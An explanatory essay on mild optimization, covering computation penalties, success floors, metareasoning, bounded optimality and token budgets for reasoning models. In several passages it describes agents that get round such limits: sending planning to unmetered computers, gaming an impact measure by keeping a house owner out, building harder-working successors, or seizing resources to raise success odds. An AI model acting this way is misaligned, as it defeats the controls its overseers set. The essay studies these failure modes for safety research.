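# Computation as the cost that a goal-bounded agent minimizes

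## What is a goal-bounded agent, and why would anyone charge it for thinking?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed so far. Designers usually express the goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. They look for the policy with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. A goal-bounded agent has a goal that it can finish, because further achievement counts for nothing once it reaches a set point, such as a 95 percent chance of success.

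Many policies may reach the set point, some modest and some extravagant, and the goal does not rank them. One proposal is to have the agent choose the policy that takes the least computation.

The idea of aiming for "enough" is older than AI safety. In the 1950s the social scientist Herbert Simon called it satisficing, which *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes as behavior organized around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. Someone who takes the first affordable flat they find near work is satisficing. *General agents contain world models* (2025) formalizes a related idea. It defines an optimal agent as a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching every goal in a given set, and a bounded agent as one whose chance of success may fall short of the optimal agent's by no more than a set margin.

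A success floor is simpler. It requires $P(\pi) \geq p$, where $P(\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds and $p$ is the minimum probability the agent must reach. An absolute floor like this can be impossible to meet, since no policy meets a floor of 0.95 on a task where the best one succeeds 60 percent of the time. A floor set relative to the best policy can always be met.

### Painting one car pink

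Suppose someone asks a very capable AI system to paint one car pink. *Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, uses this task to show why capping utility does not by itself limit effort. The system's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, so the goal looks safely small.

But the system never becomes certain that it has produced a pink car. Its camera may be faulty, or its memory of having painted the car may be corrupt. With utilities of 0 and 1, expected utility is just the probability of success, so a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance. If using a little more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the highest-ranked plan uses all the energy there is. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars raises the probability that at least one car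 is pink, even in the tenth decimal place, then doing so has the highest expected utility.

The natural repair is a success floor, which lets the system carry out any plan it finds with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This rule permits the modest plan, which the earlier one did not. It also permits every extreme plan, because 0.99999999 is above 0.95 too. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) gives an example where the order of search matters. If a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent probability, the first strategy it considers may be to make as many as physically possible. That strategy clears the threshold, so the search ends there.

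SatisfIA, a research project on agents that pursue constraints instead of maximizing an objective, makes the same point geometrically. In the space of all policies, the ones that maximize an objective typically form a tiny set, often a single policy, while the ones that bring an expected total into a given interval typically fill a region with positive volume. That region includes policies nobody would want. In the project's example, an agent told to bring the expected global mean temperature back to its pre-industrial value could do so by tossing a weighted coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

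A goal-bounded agent therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the policies that meet its success floor. It minimizes a quantity called its secondary cost. The broader aim is mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme ways to achieve it. Taylor et al. informally describe wanting an AI that does "not try so hard", and call the problem of formalizing this wide open.

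A secondary cost is one of several ways to make an agent goal-bounded. Another is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1 percent or so of actions under some base distribution. The main difficulty is finding a base distribution where the top 1 percent solves the task and a typical draw is still safe.

### Why computation

An obvious second thing for the agent to minimize is side effects, by choosing the working plan that disturbs the world least. Taylor et al. explain why this is hard. A system told to build a house with low impact may get a better score by building it and then keeping the owner out, because the owner's living there would affect the world further. A system that minimizes its impact is also still optimizing, so it may search exhaustively for odd plans that score well on the impact measure. That kind of search tends to expose flaws in the measure.

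Unlike a penalty on impact, a penalty on computation needs no theory of which changes to the world count as harmful, and engineers already measure computation. It also limits the search for plans. An impact penalty grades each plan the agent examines but leaves it free to examine a billion of them. A computation penalty grows with every extra plan examined, so the agent is less likely to find one that exploits a flaw in its goal or its other safeguards. Agents can usually manage with less computation, too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logic puzzles and found that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy (0.76 and 0.75), but Gemini 2.5 Pro generated an average of 14,416 tokens per puzzle, against 6,232 for o4-mini.

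In January 2019 Linda Linsefors proposed charging for time, in a post titled *Optimization Regularization through Time Penalty*. The agent maximizes

$$U(T) - \lambda T$$

where $U(T)$ is a bounded utility evaluated on the state of the world at one moment $T$, measured from the start of the task. The engineer sets the price $\lambda > 0$, and the agent chooses $T$. Suppose that an hour's work gives a 0.999 chance of a pink car, a second hour would raise it to 0.9999, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 per hour. The second hour buys 0.0009 of utility for 0.01, so the agent stops.

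The price also limits how long the agent will continue. Stopping immediately yields at least $U_{min}$, and stopping at time $T$ yields at most $U_{max} - \lambda T$, so the agent never continues past $(U_{max} - U_{min})/\lambda$, which is 100 hours here. Linsefors preferred a price to a fixed deadline because nobody knows in advance when returns will start to diminish.

The proposal has gaps, some of which Linsefors pointed out. If the agent is unsure whether $T$ has passed, it keeps acting for the shrinking set of possibilities in which $T$ has not passed, and its behavior may become steadily stranger. Linsefors considered adding a reward for being switched off but found no good objective definition of "off". A commenter asked how anyone would set $\lambda$ safely, and whether an agent's internal optimization is mild if it still maximizes over all plans and all values of $T$. The commenter's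 second objection applies if the agent is penalized only for elapsed time, because a fast machine can do a lot of searching in an hour.

*Laziness in AI* (Henage, 2022) argues that lazy people do not try to take over the world, so perhaps an AI should be harshly penalized for hard work, especially hard work right now. In Henage's example, half of the utility depends on staying under a work threshold for the next hour, half of the remainder on the hour after that, and so on. An agent that stays under the threshold has secured 50 percent of the utility after one hour, 75 percent after two and 87.5 percent after three. Half of the remaining utility always depends on the next hour, so a burst of effort for a distant payoff would lose the agent far more than it gained.

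In the comments under the post, Jon Garcia suggested penalizing both the energy a plan takes to carry out and the computation needed to find it. The energy penalty would lead an AI that values smiles to speak kindly to people before it would wire up their facial muscles. The computation penalty would favor plans simple enough for people to follow. Garrett Baker objected that making an AI lazy does not solve the problem of what goal it has learned, rules out anything complex or clever, and lowers the chance of disaster per action without removing it. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of being the next of the ten steps needed to build a bomb, the AI finishes the bomb after about 10,000 actions on average.

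*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, is more pessimistic. It predicts that training an AI not to overdo things would produce a surface patch that would not survive the AI becoming much more capable, or stop it from building a harder-working successor. It also doubts that companies would try, because a lazy product earns less. That commercial argument is weaker against a charge for computation than against laziness in general, since whoever runs the model pays for every calculation.

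*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) contains the proposal closest to the theory in the next section. Its "efficient thinking" measures penalize an agent for the computation it uses when deciding between actions. An agent that maximizes utility minus this penalty can do best by settling for a plan that is good enough, because searching for a better one would add to the penalty. A small model of when to stop searching illustrates this.

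### Three ways to charge

Linsefors's penalty is subtracted from utility. A second design requires a minimum level of success and minimizes the penalty subject to that requirement. Replying to the LessWrong post *Defining a limited satisficer*, a commenter named Vaniver gave the general form: minimize $n(x)$ subject to $u(x) > u_0$, where $n$ measures effort and harm to others. An agent that wants the right light in a room and searches in order of increasing $n$ would reach adjusting the curtains early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that the search almost certainly never gets there. A third design has the agent do as well as it can on a fixed budget. Designers of chess programs already do something like this when they limit search depth so that people can enjoy the game.

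An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose the agent has a modest plan that takes 10 units of computation and succeeds with probability 0.96, a careful one that takes 50 and succeeds with probability 0.999, and an extreme one that takes 1,000 and succeeds with probability 0.9999.

| Charge | Rule | Setting | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | maximize $P - \lambda C$ | $\lambda = 0.001$ | modest |
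| Price | maximize $P - \lambda C$ | $\lambda = 0.0001$ | careful |
| Success floor | minimize $C$ subject to $P \geq p$ | $p = 0.95$ | modest |
| Success floor | minimize $C$ subject to $P \geq p$ | $p = 0.999$ | careful |
| Hard cap | maximize $P$ subject to $C \leq B$ | $B = 100$ | careful |
| Hard cap | maximize $P$ subject to $C \leq B$ | $B = 1{,}000$ | extreme |

If an agent is penalized for each unit of computation, someone must decide how much success that unit is worth, and the agent may rationally give up on a hard task. If the agent must instead reach a set level of success with as little computation as possible, nobody has to make that tradeoff, but nothing limits how much computation it uses when every qualifying plan needs a lot. A cap limits computation but gives the agent no reason to use less than the cap allows.

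None of the three helps if the harmful plan is also the easiest. Another reader of the same post noticed that the scheme implicitly assumes that disrupting the world takes effort. If a plan that makes ten paperclips and kills everyone takes no more effort than a plan that only makes ten paperclips, the secondary cost gives the agent no reason to choose the harmless plan.

### Models that think in text

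A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Many current models "think" by writing out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The tokens in this working are called reasoning tokens. Developers train this habit with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behavior more likely when it earns a reward. The 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* describes how OpenAI trained its early reasoning model o1 by reinforcing chains of thought that ended in correct answers, and how o1 learned along the way to notice errors and backtrack.

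Long chains tend to help. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that accuracy in competitive programming rose roughly with the logarithm of chain length, so each doubling raised it by about the same amount. OpenAI's developer documentation puts the usual range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem. Customers cannot read these tokens but pay for them as output. They can choose an effort level, which guides how much the model thinks, and a maximum token count, which is a hard cap in the sense above. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the customer may pay without receiving a visible answer.

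### What to count

Counted computation is the part of the total computation that the charge measures. It could be measured in wall-clock time, steps, tokens, arithmetic operations, energy or money.

Tokens are the usual measure of computation for language models. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test built on school examinations, counts them because each token corresponds to one pass through the network and one billing unit, and because providers report the number even when they hide the reasoning. But tokens do not all take the same amount of computation. With standard attention, the mechanism by which a model consults its earlier text, arithmetic grows with the square of the length, so a chain twice as long takes about four times the work. In the competitive programming study, where responses averaged around 100,000 tokens, a single training step took about four hours on 256 processors.

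Time and token count no longer rise together when a model works in parallel. *ParaThinker* (2025) had a small model follow up to eight lines of reasoning at once. This multiplied the token count but increased the waiting time only slightly, and under some budgets the wait even fell, because the system stopped when the first line finished. An agent that minimizes time therefore has good reason to think in parallel. Steps are an even coarser measure, because a step defined as one action in the world can include any amount of thought.

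Energy is the closest measure of the physical cost of computation, but it depends on many things the agent does not control. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares a processor serving 16 requests together with one serving a single request. For very short answers, serving 16 together reduced energy per token more than sixfold when each request carried 512 tokens of context, but by a factor of only 1.17 at about 4,000 tokens. The same reasoning could therefore use several times more energy when the processor has few other requests to serve than when it is busy.

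A charge in dollars also depends on the seller's prices. On 500 of the hardest questions in a standard mathematics test, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times more per question than other models but took at most about 10 times longer, so charging in dollars can penalize thinking far more than charging in seconds.

A penalty on computation could cover deliberation, which is computation spent choosing what to do, execution, which is computation spent doing it, or both. Only deliberation bears directly on how hard an agent searches. Kinniment doubts that anyone could separate the two in practice and expects a working penalty to fall on both. Such a penalty would also favor plans that take little computation to carry out, whether or not those plans are mild.

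Whichever unit the designer uses to measure computation, the agent gains by lowering that number, and it can do so in ways nobody intended. It might learn shortcuts whose failures nobody measures, or it might move its planning to where it isn't counted instead of planning less.

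## When should an agent that pays for thinking stop and act?

When computation has a cost, an agent must choose how much to compute before acting, as well as which action to take. The theory of rational metareasoning treats the amount of computing as a decision with its own costs and benefits. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing calculations by how much they are likely to improve a decision. Good wanted to use this method to control a chess program's search. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

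### The value of computation

Suppose a driver knows a road that gets her to work on time with probability 0.6. There is also a new road, which she thinks is equally likely to be always on time or never on time. Without further thought she takes the familiar road, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Ten minutes with a map would tell her whether the new road is always on time. There is a 0.5 chance that it is, in which case she would take it. Otherwise she would keep her 0.6 chance on the familiar road. Her overall chance of arriving on time would be 0.8, so she should study the map if the 0.2 gain is worth more to her than the ten minutes.

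If instead the new road had at most a 0.55 probability of getting her there on time, the map would be worthless however much she learned from it, because she would take the same road anyway. A computation is worth doing only if it could change what the agent does.

The value of computation makes this exact. Let $b$ stand for the agent's beliefs after the computations it has done so far, and let $\mu_i(b)$ be the expected utility of action $i$ given those beliefs. An agent that stops now takes the best-looking action and receives $\max_i \mu_i(b)$. Suppose it instead performs computation $e$, continues in the best way from there, and stops after $N$ computations that cost $c$ each. Then

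$$\mathrm{VOC}(e,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(b_N) - cN\big] - \max_i \mu_i(b)$$

where $b_N$ is what the agent believes when it stops, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything the computations might reveal. The rule is to perform the computation with the highest value, and to stop and act when no computation has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) writes the rule with an explicit "stop" action that the agent can choose at any point instead of another computation.

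Applying this formula exactly is hard, since the value of the next computation depends on all the computations that might follow it. Russell and Wefald simplified it with what they called the single-step assumption, which values each computation as if it were the last one before acting:

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(e,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(b_1)\big] - \max_i \mu_i(b) - c$$

Russell and Wefald built a program for the board game Othello on the single-step assumption. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they report that it soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard way of searching game positions, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function to judge positions, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine. The paper also shows that the single-step assumption does not hold in general.

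### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

An agent often needs more than one piece of evidence to change its mind. Suppose it has a reliable option that succeeds 70 percent of the time, and a new option whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It can simulate the new option at a cost of 0.001 per simulation. After $n$ simulations with $s$ successes, the agent estimates the new option's success rate as $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is 1/2 before any simulations.

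One successful simulation raises the estimate to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. No single simulation can change the agent's choice, so the one-step value is −0.001 and an agent that looks one step ahead stops without simulating. But two successes in a row, which occur with probability 1/3, raise the estimate to 3/4 and improve the decision by 0.05, for an average gain of about 0.017. If the agent gives up after an initial failure, it needs 1.5 simulations on average, which cost 0.0015. The one-step agent therefore skips simulations whose average gain is more than ten times their cost.

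Hay and his coauthors avoid this by modeling the whole deliberation as a Markov decision process, in which each choice yields a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. A state is the list of results the agent has computed so far. In each state the agent either performs another computation, for a reward of $-c$, or stops, for a reward of $\max_i \mu_i$. The best policy maximizes the expected quality of the final decision minus the total cost of reaching it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which restates the theory for language models, explains that planning needs this treatment because the value of expanding one branch of a decision tree depends on which other branches the agent goes on to expand.

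The sequential version yields several results about stopping. If the one-step rule recommends computing, then so does the best policy, so the one-step rule errs only by stopping too soon. The two agree about stopping when the one-step rule would also stop in every state the agent could reach from there by computing more. Hay and colleagues also derive a ceiling on the average amount of thinking. The best policy's expected number of computations is at most

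$$\frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i] - \max_i \mu_i\Big)$$

where $U_i$ is the true utility of action $i$. The bracket is the value of perfect information, meaning how much better the agent would do on average if it knew every outcome before choosing. In the example above that is 0.85 minus 0.7, so at a cost of 0.001 the agent runs at most 150 simulations on average.

The ceiling does not apply to every individual decision. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and the other has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds that its rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If the cost of computation is low enough, the best policy keeps simulating as long as the counts differ by no more than one. Successes and failures can alternate indefinitely, although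 long runs are exponentially unlikely and the policy eventually stops with probability one. An engineer who wants a guarantee about each decision therefore has to set a limit on computation as well as a cost, which the same framework allows.

Finding the best policy exactly usually takes too much computation, so the paper proposes an intermediate rule called blinkered. For each option, this rule considers any number of further computations about that option alone. In simulated choices among 25 options, the blinkered rule did significantly better than all the others. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because it soon reached positions where no single simulation could change its choice.

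Hay and his coauthors also tested a related rule in the game of Go. They modified a strong program, Pachi, so that it stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulated game fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulated games per move, the modified program won 64 percent of its games against a version using UCT, the usual method for choosing which games to simulate. The gain was greatest with a moderate number of simulations per move. With very few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little.

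### Kinniment's model of a search for plans

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* ends with a model simple enough that the stopping rule can be solved by hand. Kinniment first describes the model as a slot machine. A player pays for each ticket, the machine prints a random number between 0 and 1 on it, and the player can cash in only the highest ticket. In the version about agents, each ticket represents a plan, its number represents how well the plan would accomplish the task, and its price represents the computation needed to find and evaluate the plan.

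Let $m$ be the value of the best plan so far and $c$ the cost of drawing another. A new plan helps only if its value $x$ is above $m$, and then it helps by $x - m$. Since all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average improvement is

$$\int_m^1 (x-m)\,dx = \frac{(1-m)^2}{2}$$

The agent should stop when this is less than $c$, which happens when

$$m > 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

With a cost of 0.02 per draw, the threshold is $1 - \sqrt{0.04} = 0.8$. One draw in five exceeds 0.8, so an agent whose default plan is worth nothing draws five plans on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The accepted plan's value is uniform between 0.8 and 1, so it averages 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after the cost of drawing. Cutting the cost per draw to a quarter, 0.005, raises the threshold to 0.9 and doubles the average number of draws to ten.

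| Cost per draw | Threshold | Average draws | Average value of accepted plan | Average cost | Average net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

The expected net value of searching equals the threshold, because an agent holding a plan worth exactly that much is indifferent between keeping it and searching on. If the cost of drawing a plan is above 0.5, the agent draws none, because an average plan is worth only 0.5.

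In this model, the agent only needs to look one step ahead to decide when to stop. The best plan so far never gets worse, so once another draw is not worth its cost, no later draw will be either. Under that condition, the one-step rule agrees with the best policy.

This agent maximizes expected utility throughout, though it looks like a satisficer to an outside observer, and the cost of searching determines what counts as good enough. Kinniment thinks this might make the behavior more durable than a satisficing rule imposed from outside. An agent with such a rule might achieve its own goal better by removing the rule, whereas this agent would lose utility by searching longer.

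The agent in this model is also exactly equivalent to one of Jessica Taylor's quantilizers. An agent that accepts the first plan above 0.8 is choosing at random from the top 20 percent of the plans it might draw. In general, it chooses from the top $\sqrt{2c}$ share of a base distribution set by whatever process proposes its plans. It therefore shares the quantilizer's main problem. If one in a hundred acceptable plans is a disaster, the agent picks a disaster one time in a hundred, whatever the value of $c$.

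### What the model assumes

The stopping rule is simple largely because it rests on assumptions that real agents may not satisfy. It assumes that every plan takes the same amount of computation to draw, that the plans' values are independent, and that the agent knows the distribution of those values. It also assumes that evaluating a plan reveals its exact value, that the agent can return to any plan it has already seen, and that all the computation used for search counts but execution does not.

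If the agent is wrong about the distribution, it may never stop. Suppose it believes that values range uniformly from 0 to 2 when in fact none exceeds 1. At a cost of 0.02, its threshold is about 1.72. No plan reaches that threshold, so the agent will search forever unless it learns from its failures and revises its beliefs.

Charging for computation produces a mild search here partly because the goal is bounded, so one more draw can never gain more than the distance from the current plan to full success. Suppose instead that one plan in a thousand were worth 1,000 and the rest were worth between 0 and 1. Each draw would then offer an average gain of about 1 from the rare plan alone, which is 50 times the cost, so the agent would keep searching until it found that plan, after about 1,000 draws on average.

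The cost of a draw also depends on the agent's efficiency. If the engineer charges for arithmetic and a more efficient agent needs only a hundredth as much to evaluate each plan, $c$ falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. The threshold rises to 0.98, and the agent draws 50 plans instead of five while using a tenth as much computation in total. A fixed price on computation therefore does less to keep the agent from choosing an extreme plan than the first row of the table suggests, and the engineer would have to raise the price as the agent improved.

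Kinniment cautions that the model may not fit real agents, which may not know what more deliberation would bring and which gain information by acting as well as by thinking. The best way for them to deliberate may be less simple and less safe than stopping at a threshold. Kinniment also describes an agent that solves puzzles of increasing difficulty under a penalty for computation. Once it is confident in its answers, further checking loses more to the penalty than it gains, so the agent does best to compute as little as possible, perhaps by switching itself off. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty too high, it does best to give up as soon as it realizes this.

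### The regress

In Kinniment's model, the agent needs only one comparison, between the best plan and a threshold, to decide whether to keep thinking. But in most problems, deciding how much to think would itself take thought. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) argue in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that metareasoning therefore cannot be the formal solution to the problem of limited resources.

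Ortega and his coauthors start with an agent that wants to maximize $U(\pi)$, the utility of policy $\pi$, but lacks the resources to search for the best policy. Metareasoning has the agent maximize $U'(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$ instead, where $C(\pi)$ is the cost of evaluating the policy. But the agent is again maximizing a utility function over all policies, which is the kind of problem it could not solve at the start. Evaluating $U'$ also takes computation, so the agent should subtract $C'(\pi)$, then $C''(\pi)$, and so on without end. Each new problem is typically harder than the one before it. They conclude that an agent cannot fully take account of its own resources for deliberation.

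There is evidence that approximate metareasoning can be worth the computation it uses. The conference version of *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for learning to approximate the value of computation. The method came close to the best possible performance on deciding when to stop, dividing computation among several options, and planning. In an emergency-management scenario, it was still useful after counting the computation used by the metareasoning itself. Psychologists use the same decision process to model how people plan, and some developers train language models on a reward of the same form. In each case, the computationally heavy work of learning when to stop happens beforehand, and the agent only has to apply what it learned.

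Ortega and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the agent does not weigh its costs. It tries to maximize its utility until something interrupts it at a moment it could not foresee, then acts on the best policy it has found. To an outside observer, it appears to have deliberately balanced utility against the cost of thinking. One of their examples is finding the longest straw in a huge, disordered heap. Measuring every straw is impractical, so a sensible person measures straws at random until one is long enough.

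To put a number on the difficulty of such a search, they start from the share $p$ of options that would be acceptable. Sampling at random takes $1/p$ draws on average. They also require costs to add up when a search proceeds in stages, so narrowing the options to one in ten and then to one in ten of those must cost as much as narrowing them to one in a hundred directly. Only a logarithm does this, so the cost is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1/p)$, where $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between information and utility. From this they derive what the agent maximizes:

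$$F[P] = \sum_x P(x)\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the probability that the agent would choose option $x$ before deliberating, and $P(x)$ is the probability afterwards. The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has shifted these probabilities. The best $P(x)$ is proportional to $Q(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}$. If two options have utilities 1 and 0 and the agent has no initial preference between them, it chooses the better one 50 percent of the time at $\alpha = 0$, about 73 percent at $\alpha = 1$ and more than 99 percent at $\alpha = 5$.

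An agent can make this kind of choice without examining every policy. It draws policies at random from $Q$ and accepts or rejects each one with a probability that favors higher utility. In a simulation with a million policies, average utility rose with search effort, but with diminishing returns. The number of policies the agent had to inspect depended on how utilities were distributed, not on the total number of policies.

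This information cost differs from a penalty on computation. The formula penalizes departures from $Q$, so an agent could run a billion calculations, end up with the same choice probabilities it started with, and incur no penalty. The penalty would make an agent mild if $Q$ were a safe set of habits, which the quantilizer also requires.

### Choosing the best program instead of the best thought

Two decades before Ortega's paper, Russell and Subramanian avoided the regress that arises when an agent must find the best amount of thinking for each decision as it comes. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they have the designer choose one program for the machine to run, because designers control programs, and programs produce both actions and computations.

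They reach this position by comparing four standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which no real machine can do because working it out takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually works out what would have been the right action when it began, and a chess program of this kind might find the right move $10^{50}$ times too late. An agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision, but its metareasoning takes time as well, and is often harder than the original problem. A bounded-optimal agent does as well as its machine allows. Formally, its program is

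$$l_{opt} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. $V$ is the average utility of what happens when program $l$ runs on that machine in those environments.

A program may spend some of its time metareasoning if that helps. This time needs no separate term, because it already affects how well the program performs. In tournament chess, for example, a program that searched until it found the perfect move would lose on time, which would lower its value $V$. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. It can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters. Some program therefore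 always meets this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality.

A best program can exist without anyone knowing what it is, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they have not found the one for chess. Finding it also takes computation, which the definition does not count. But the designer does that computation once, for a program that may make millions of decisions, while an agent that reasoned about its reasoning would need extra computation for every decision.

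### The mail sorter

One example is a machine that reads the zip codes on letters and drops each letter into a bin. It can run several recognition procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. If it is still computing when the next letter arrives, it must use its best answer so far, or send the letter to the reject bin if it has none.

How long an agent should think depends on how the environment penalizes delay. With a known deadline, the best program runs the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay lowers the result's value by a fixed amount $c$, the best program runs the procedure with the highest $q - ct$, where $q$ is its quality and $t$ its running time. If the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in a row can be better. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely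 to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The 7-second procedure has a 30 percent chance of finishing in time, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected value of 0.25, which no other program made from these procedures can beat.

Russell and Subramanian simulated the sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds and letters arriving at random. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 percent, with no additional computing power. When they made the arrival times more variable, the single network did worse, while the sequence's performance changed little.

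Because exact optimality is too strict a standard for most interesting problems, they also define a looser, asymptotic version. A program $l$ meets it if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every level of complexity $n$ above $n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

where $V^*$ is a program's worst result in any environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to do as well as any rival in hard environments. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they call a sorting algorithm efficient without caring whether it runs twice as slowly as another.

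The looser standard lets a designer build one program for many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, keeping the best answer so far. In the three-procedure example, running this program on a machine four times faster gives an answer at every moment that is at least as good as the best sequence gives on the original machine. But when delay lowers an answer's value at a steady rate and there is no deadline, the program has no rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving it an aspiration level, and it stops once it has an answer of that quality. This is Simon's idea of "good enough", with a level that the designer calculates in advance.

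### Where the cost of thinking comes from

In bounded optimality, the cost of computation comes entirely from the environment. Utility depends on what happens in the world, such as letters sorted into the right bins or games won before the clock runs out, and thinking matters only through its effects there. Russell and Subramanian's examples of a fixed cost of time include consulting a lawyer and keeping a taxi waiting. *Metareasoning for planning under uncertainty* gives the example of a drone that must fight gravity while it thinks. If nothing is urgent and the processor would otherwise be idle, the bounded-optimal program has no reason to stop early and may search as long and as hard as it can.

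The safety proposal adds an artificial penalty for computation to make the agent think less than the environment would warrant, so if the penalty works, the agent does somewhat worse on the task than its machine allows. The proposal can still fit Russell and Subramanian's framework if the designer puts the penalty in the utility function. The best program is then the one with the highest combined score for task performance and computation, and the agent doesn't have to work out the optimal amount of thinking at each decision. This requires one change to their setup, in which utility depends on the states of the environment and not on what happens inside the machine. The utility function has to cover the machine's workings as part of the world, which is why Kinniment writes about embedded agents, whose thinking is itself a physical process in their surroundings.

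One advantage of artificial prices over natural ones is that the designer can set them. Faster processors lower the natural price of computation for a mail sorter, so its best program computes more. A designer who wants to prevent this can raise the artificial price.

An agent cannot avoid a natural cost, such as delay, by relabeling its computation. If a mail sorter sends a difficult zip code to a second computer and the answer comes back late, the letter is as late as if the sorter had done the work itself. If the answer comes back sooner, the sorter has improved. An artificial cost, however, applies only to counted computation, so an agent can reduce it by sending its planning to an unmetered computer, without doing any less computation overall. By the definition of bounded optimality, a program that does this is a better program for the goal its designer wrote down.

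## What happens when success is fixed in advance and computation is minimized?

An agent that minimizes computation under a success floor $p$ faces this problem:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[C(\pi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\pi) \geq p$$

Here $C(\pi)$ is the computation that policy $\pi$ uses. The formula averages it because a policy may need more computation on some runs than on others. Recent papers on language models define closely related problems. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines the smallest work budget that gives a model at least a set probability of returning a good enough response. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, define the effort a task should take as the fewest resources with which a course of action can succeed with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

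### One price and one floor

Suppose an agent reasons for $n$ tokens and then answers, and its answer is right with probability

$$P(n) = 1 - e^{-n/s}$$

The number $s$ measures how hard the task is. The agent has a 63 percent chance of being right after $s$ tokens, 86 percent after $2s$ and 95 percent after about $3s$. To meet a floor of $p$ it needs

$$n = s \ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

tokens. With a floor of 0.95, that is about 3,000 tokens when $s$ is 1,000 and about 30,000 when $s$ is 10,000.

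Now replace the floor with a price $\lambda$ per token, so that the agent maximizes $P(n) - \lambda n$. It should keep reasoning until the next token adds less than $\lambda$ to its chance of success. This happens at

$$n = s \ln\frac{1}{\lambda s}$$

and leaves it with a success rate of $1 - \lambda s$. At a price of 0.00005 per token, the agent again uses about 3,000 tokens on the first task and succeeds 95 percent of the time. On the second task it uses about 6,900 tokens and succeeds half the time. Once $s$ reaches 20,000, even the first token adds no more than it costs, so the agent doesn't think at all.

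| Difficulty $s$ | Tokens with a 0.95 floor | Tokens at a price of 0.00005 | Success at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 530 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 6,900 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 6,900 | 50% |
| 15,000 | 45,000 | 4,300 | 25% |
| 20,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0% |

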